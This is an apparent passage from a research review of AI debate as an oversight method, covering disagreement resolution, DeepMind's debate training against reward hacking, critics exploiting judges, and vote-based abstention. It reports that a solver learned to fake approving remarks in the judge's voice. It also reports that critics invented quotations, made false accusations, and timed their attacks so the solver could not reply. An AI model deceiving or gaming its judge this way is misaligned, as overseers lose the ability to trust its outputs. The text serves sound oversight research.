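A random choice between the two models' answers would be right half the time, so on average the debates gave these judges no useful information about which model to believe. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, models and judge. The average gain was about 15 points for Gemma-3-4B and 10 for GPT-4o-mini. In a separate comparison with one pair of models, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by 6.3 points, but stronger judges did about three or four points better with debate.

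The weak judges gained because they had little left to decide. In the cases the researchers counted, the models agreed on an answer 607 times, and GPT-4o-mini adopted that answer 605 times. The method therefore mostly measures whether two stronger models can find the right answer together. On average, their answers after debate were slightly less accurate than the more accurate model's first answers, although a developer may not know in advance which model is more accurate.

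A judge that abstained only when the models still disagreed at the end would have missed almost all the errors. The models still disagreed in only 12 of 619 cases, or about 2%, whereas the overall error rate was about 38%. In almost all the errors, then, they had agreed on a wrong answer. Their initial disagreement would have been a better warning, since they had disagreed at the start on every one of these questions.

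Jiang and colleagues assume that both models try to find the truth, and they did not use the method for training. If a policy earned a reward whenever the judge accepted an answer both models agreed on, it could learn to agree too readily.

### Training a policy with a critic

The experiments described so far used fixed models, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train them. Earlier training experiments used reading questions with two possible answers, and assigned debaters to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to find a clear benefit for the judge.

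*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) describes a larger experiment at Google DeepMind in which the policy wrote its own solutions to competition mathematics problems. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

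The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- **Judge only:** The policy writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- **Debate:** The policy writes a solution, a critic writes an objection, and the judge reads both before deciding.
- **Answer key:** Software compares the final answer with the correct one.

One model played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions. In each role, it could reason privately before writing its visible response. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. If six votes were in its favor, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except when they trained with the answer key.

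They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. Without a critic, reliability fell steadily during training, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy leveled off near its peak.

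Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate. On problems held out from training, it was 72.6% with the judge only, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge only and the answer key.

That percentage is a rough estimate based on three runs with the judge only, four runs of debate with different settings and one run with the answer key. The researchers also warn that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

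The stable accuracy after the peak may matter more in practice. A developer without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall, because the reward is still rising. Debate reduces the accuracy lost by training for too long, though it took more steps to reach its peak. The researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

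### What the solver learned without a critic

Without an opponent, the solver learned to write comments in the voices of the judge and the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while new ones arrive, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver counted 128 by assuming that the last letter would always be typed first, although that letter might arrive later or might already have been typed before lunch. The solver then invented remarks in which the judge and the critic called the reasoning correct and easy to follow, and the actual judge accepted the solution.

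An option to abstain would probably not have helped much by then, because the judge no longer showed much doubt. Under debate, the solver did not develop the same impersonation, but it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The researchers also tested whether a weaker judge needed more debate. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its reliability was worst without a critic, better with one and best when the solver could also reply. With the reply, the policy was almost as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a single critique. Adding the reply did not help when the judge was the normal one.

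Two simpler changes to the judge-only training did not work. When the judge compared pairs of solutions instead of assessing them one at a time, the solver exploited it faster. When the solver had to divide its solution into short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its responses grew longer and it won on almost every problem. According to the researchers' summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this.

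Even with a limit, the critic did not behave as the researchers had hoped. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward depended only on getting solutions rejected, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

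The developers compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. They plan to keep only the solver's first response when they deploy the model, so users would not see a dishonest critic's arguments. But a false objection still matters during training if it makes the judge reject a correct solution. The word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

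*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses concurrent work by a separate team, which ran a similar experiment on easier math problems. In that experiment, the critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, critics first called the solution correct and then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

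The solver's accuracy still rose in that experiment. This is possible because training compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose harsh critiques reduce the acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 30% to 5% for wrong ones. Correct solutions still get more reward on average, although the gap in acceptance rates shrinks from 60 percentage points to 25. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, the gap would be zero and the solver would learn nothing.

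Critics tended to exploit a weak judge in both experiments, but the results differ on whether the judge stays reliable. The word limit is one possible reason for the difference. The DeepMind researchers also note that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led that team to limit the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens.

### Whether the critic needs training

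If critics learn to exploit judges, a developer might prefer one that does not learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment explored this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), using selection as a low-compute substitute for training. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proofs, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then scored every combination on how likely the solution was to be correct.

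The researchers imitated training by choosing the solution with the highest score from a random sample of up to 20. They imitated a trained critic similarly, by choosing the critiques that lowered the score most. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone reduced their accuracy, as reward hacking would. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference.

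For example, suppose a right solution scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 after three different critiques, and a wrong one scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Averaged over the critiques, the right solution leads by 0.70 to 0.53. After the strongest critique of each, it leads by 0.6 to 0.2. The better critic widens the gap but doesn't change which solution scores higher.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where early tests with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The results may differ because a policy in training can gradually learn what a fixed critic misses, while selection can only choose from the 50 existing solutions. Arcadia Alignment also points out that selecting solutions for one problem cannot reveal tricks that work across many problems. Its results were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

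### Eight votes as a measure of doubt

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge had to name a winner every time. Its uncertainty could still affect the reward, because it might vote differently when it read the same debate again. Four acceptances in eight readings gave the solver a reward of 0.5.

Averaging the judge's votes produces a graded reward, not an abstention. If the judge accepts a solution with probability p, the expected reward is p whether it votes once or eight times. More votes only reduce the random variation. For a solution that the judge accepts half the time, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.5 with one vote to about 0.18 with eight.

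The policy can therefore still gain from causing doubt. If a wrong solution would otherwise get no votes, making it confusing enough to split the judge's votes evenly earns the policy a reward of 0.5, half of what it would get for convincing the judge completely. The critic has the same incentive when a solution is correct. The DeepMind researchers observed that complaints about ambiguous wording sometimes won the critic part of the reward, but rarely a majority of the votes.

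The effect of a split vote, like that of an abstention scored 0.5, depends on the rest of the group. The DeepMind algorithm is proprietary, but under GRPO, a solution with four of eight votes would get the same advantage as one with all eight if the other solutions in the group got none.

A developer could turn the same votes into abstentions, for instance by giving a verdict only when at least seven of the eight agree. Under this rule, the judge would abstain 93% of the time if each vote had a 50% chance of accepting the solution, and 6% of the time if that chance were 95%. Close cases would get no reward instead of a middling one, but the developer would still have to decide what the training algorithm does with them. Wrong solutions that the judge accepts in all eight votes would still pass, as they do when the votes are averaged.

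Graded scores are also more practical for selecting the best solution, which requires fine distinctions. Arcadia Alignment used the judge's token probability instead of repeated votes because, with only five votes, many solutions might tie at five out of five. Abstaining on close cases would discard even more of the differences between solutions.

### Debate training with an option to abstain

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a judge that could abstain and measured the effect of that option. The closest is a single remark in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that, in preliminary experiments, "permitting draws" or using a fixed critic performed similarly to or worse than training without a critic.

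The remark is weak evidence about abstention because it gives no numbers and leaves out who could declare a draw and how much reward each side received for one. The researchers conclude from these tests that the critic has to train alongside the solver. That could explain the result with a fixed critic, but not why draws failed to help.

One possible reason is the incentive described in the last section. A draw helps the side that is about to lose, so that side gains by making the debate hard to settle.

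The separate team's judge chose among three verdicts instead of two. The team was unsure whether it had defined them well and suggested that critics might exploit the judge less if the verdicts were defined differently. It did not report a comparison with a two-verdict judge, so the effect of a third option remains unknown.
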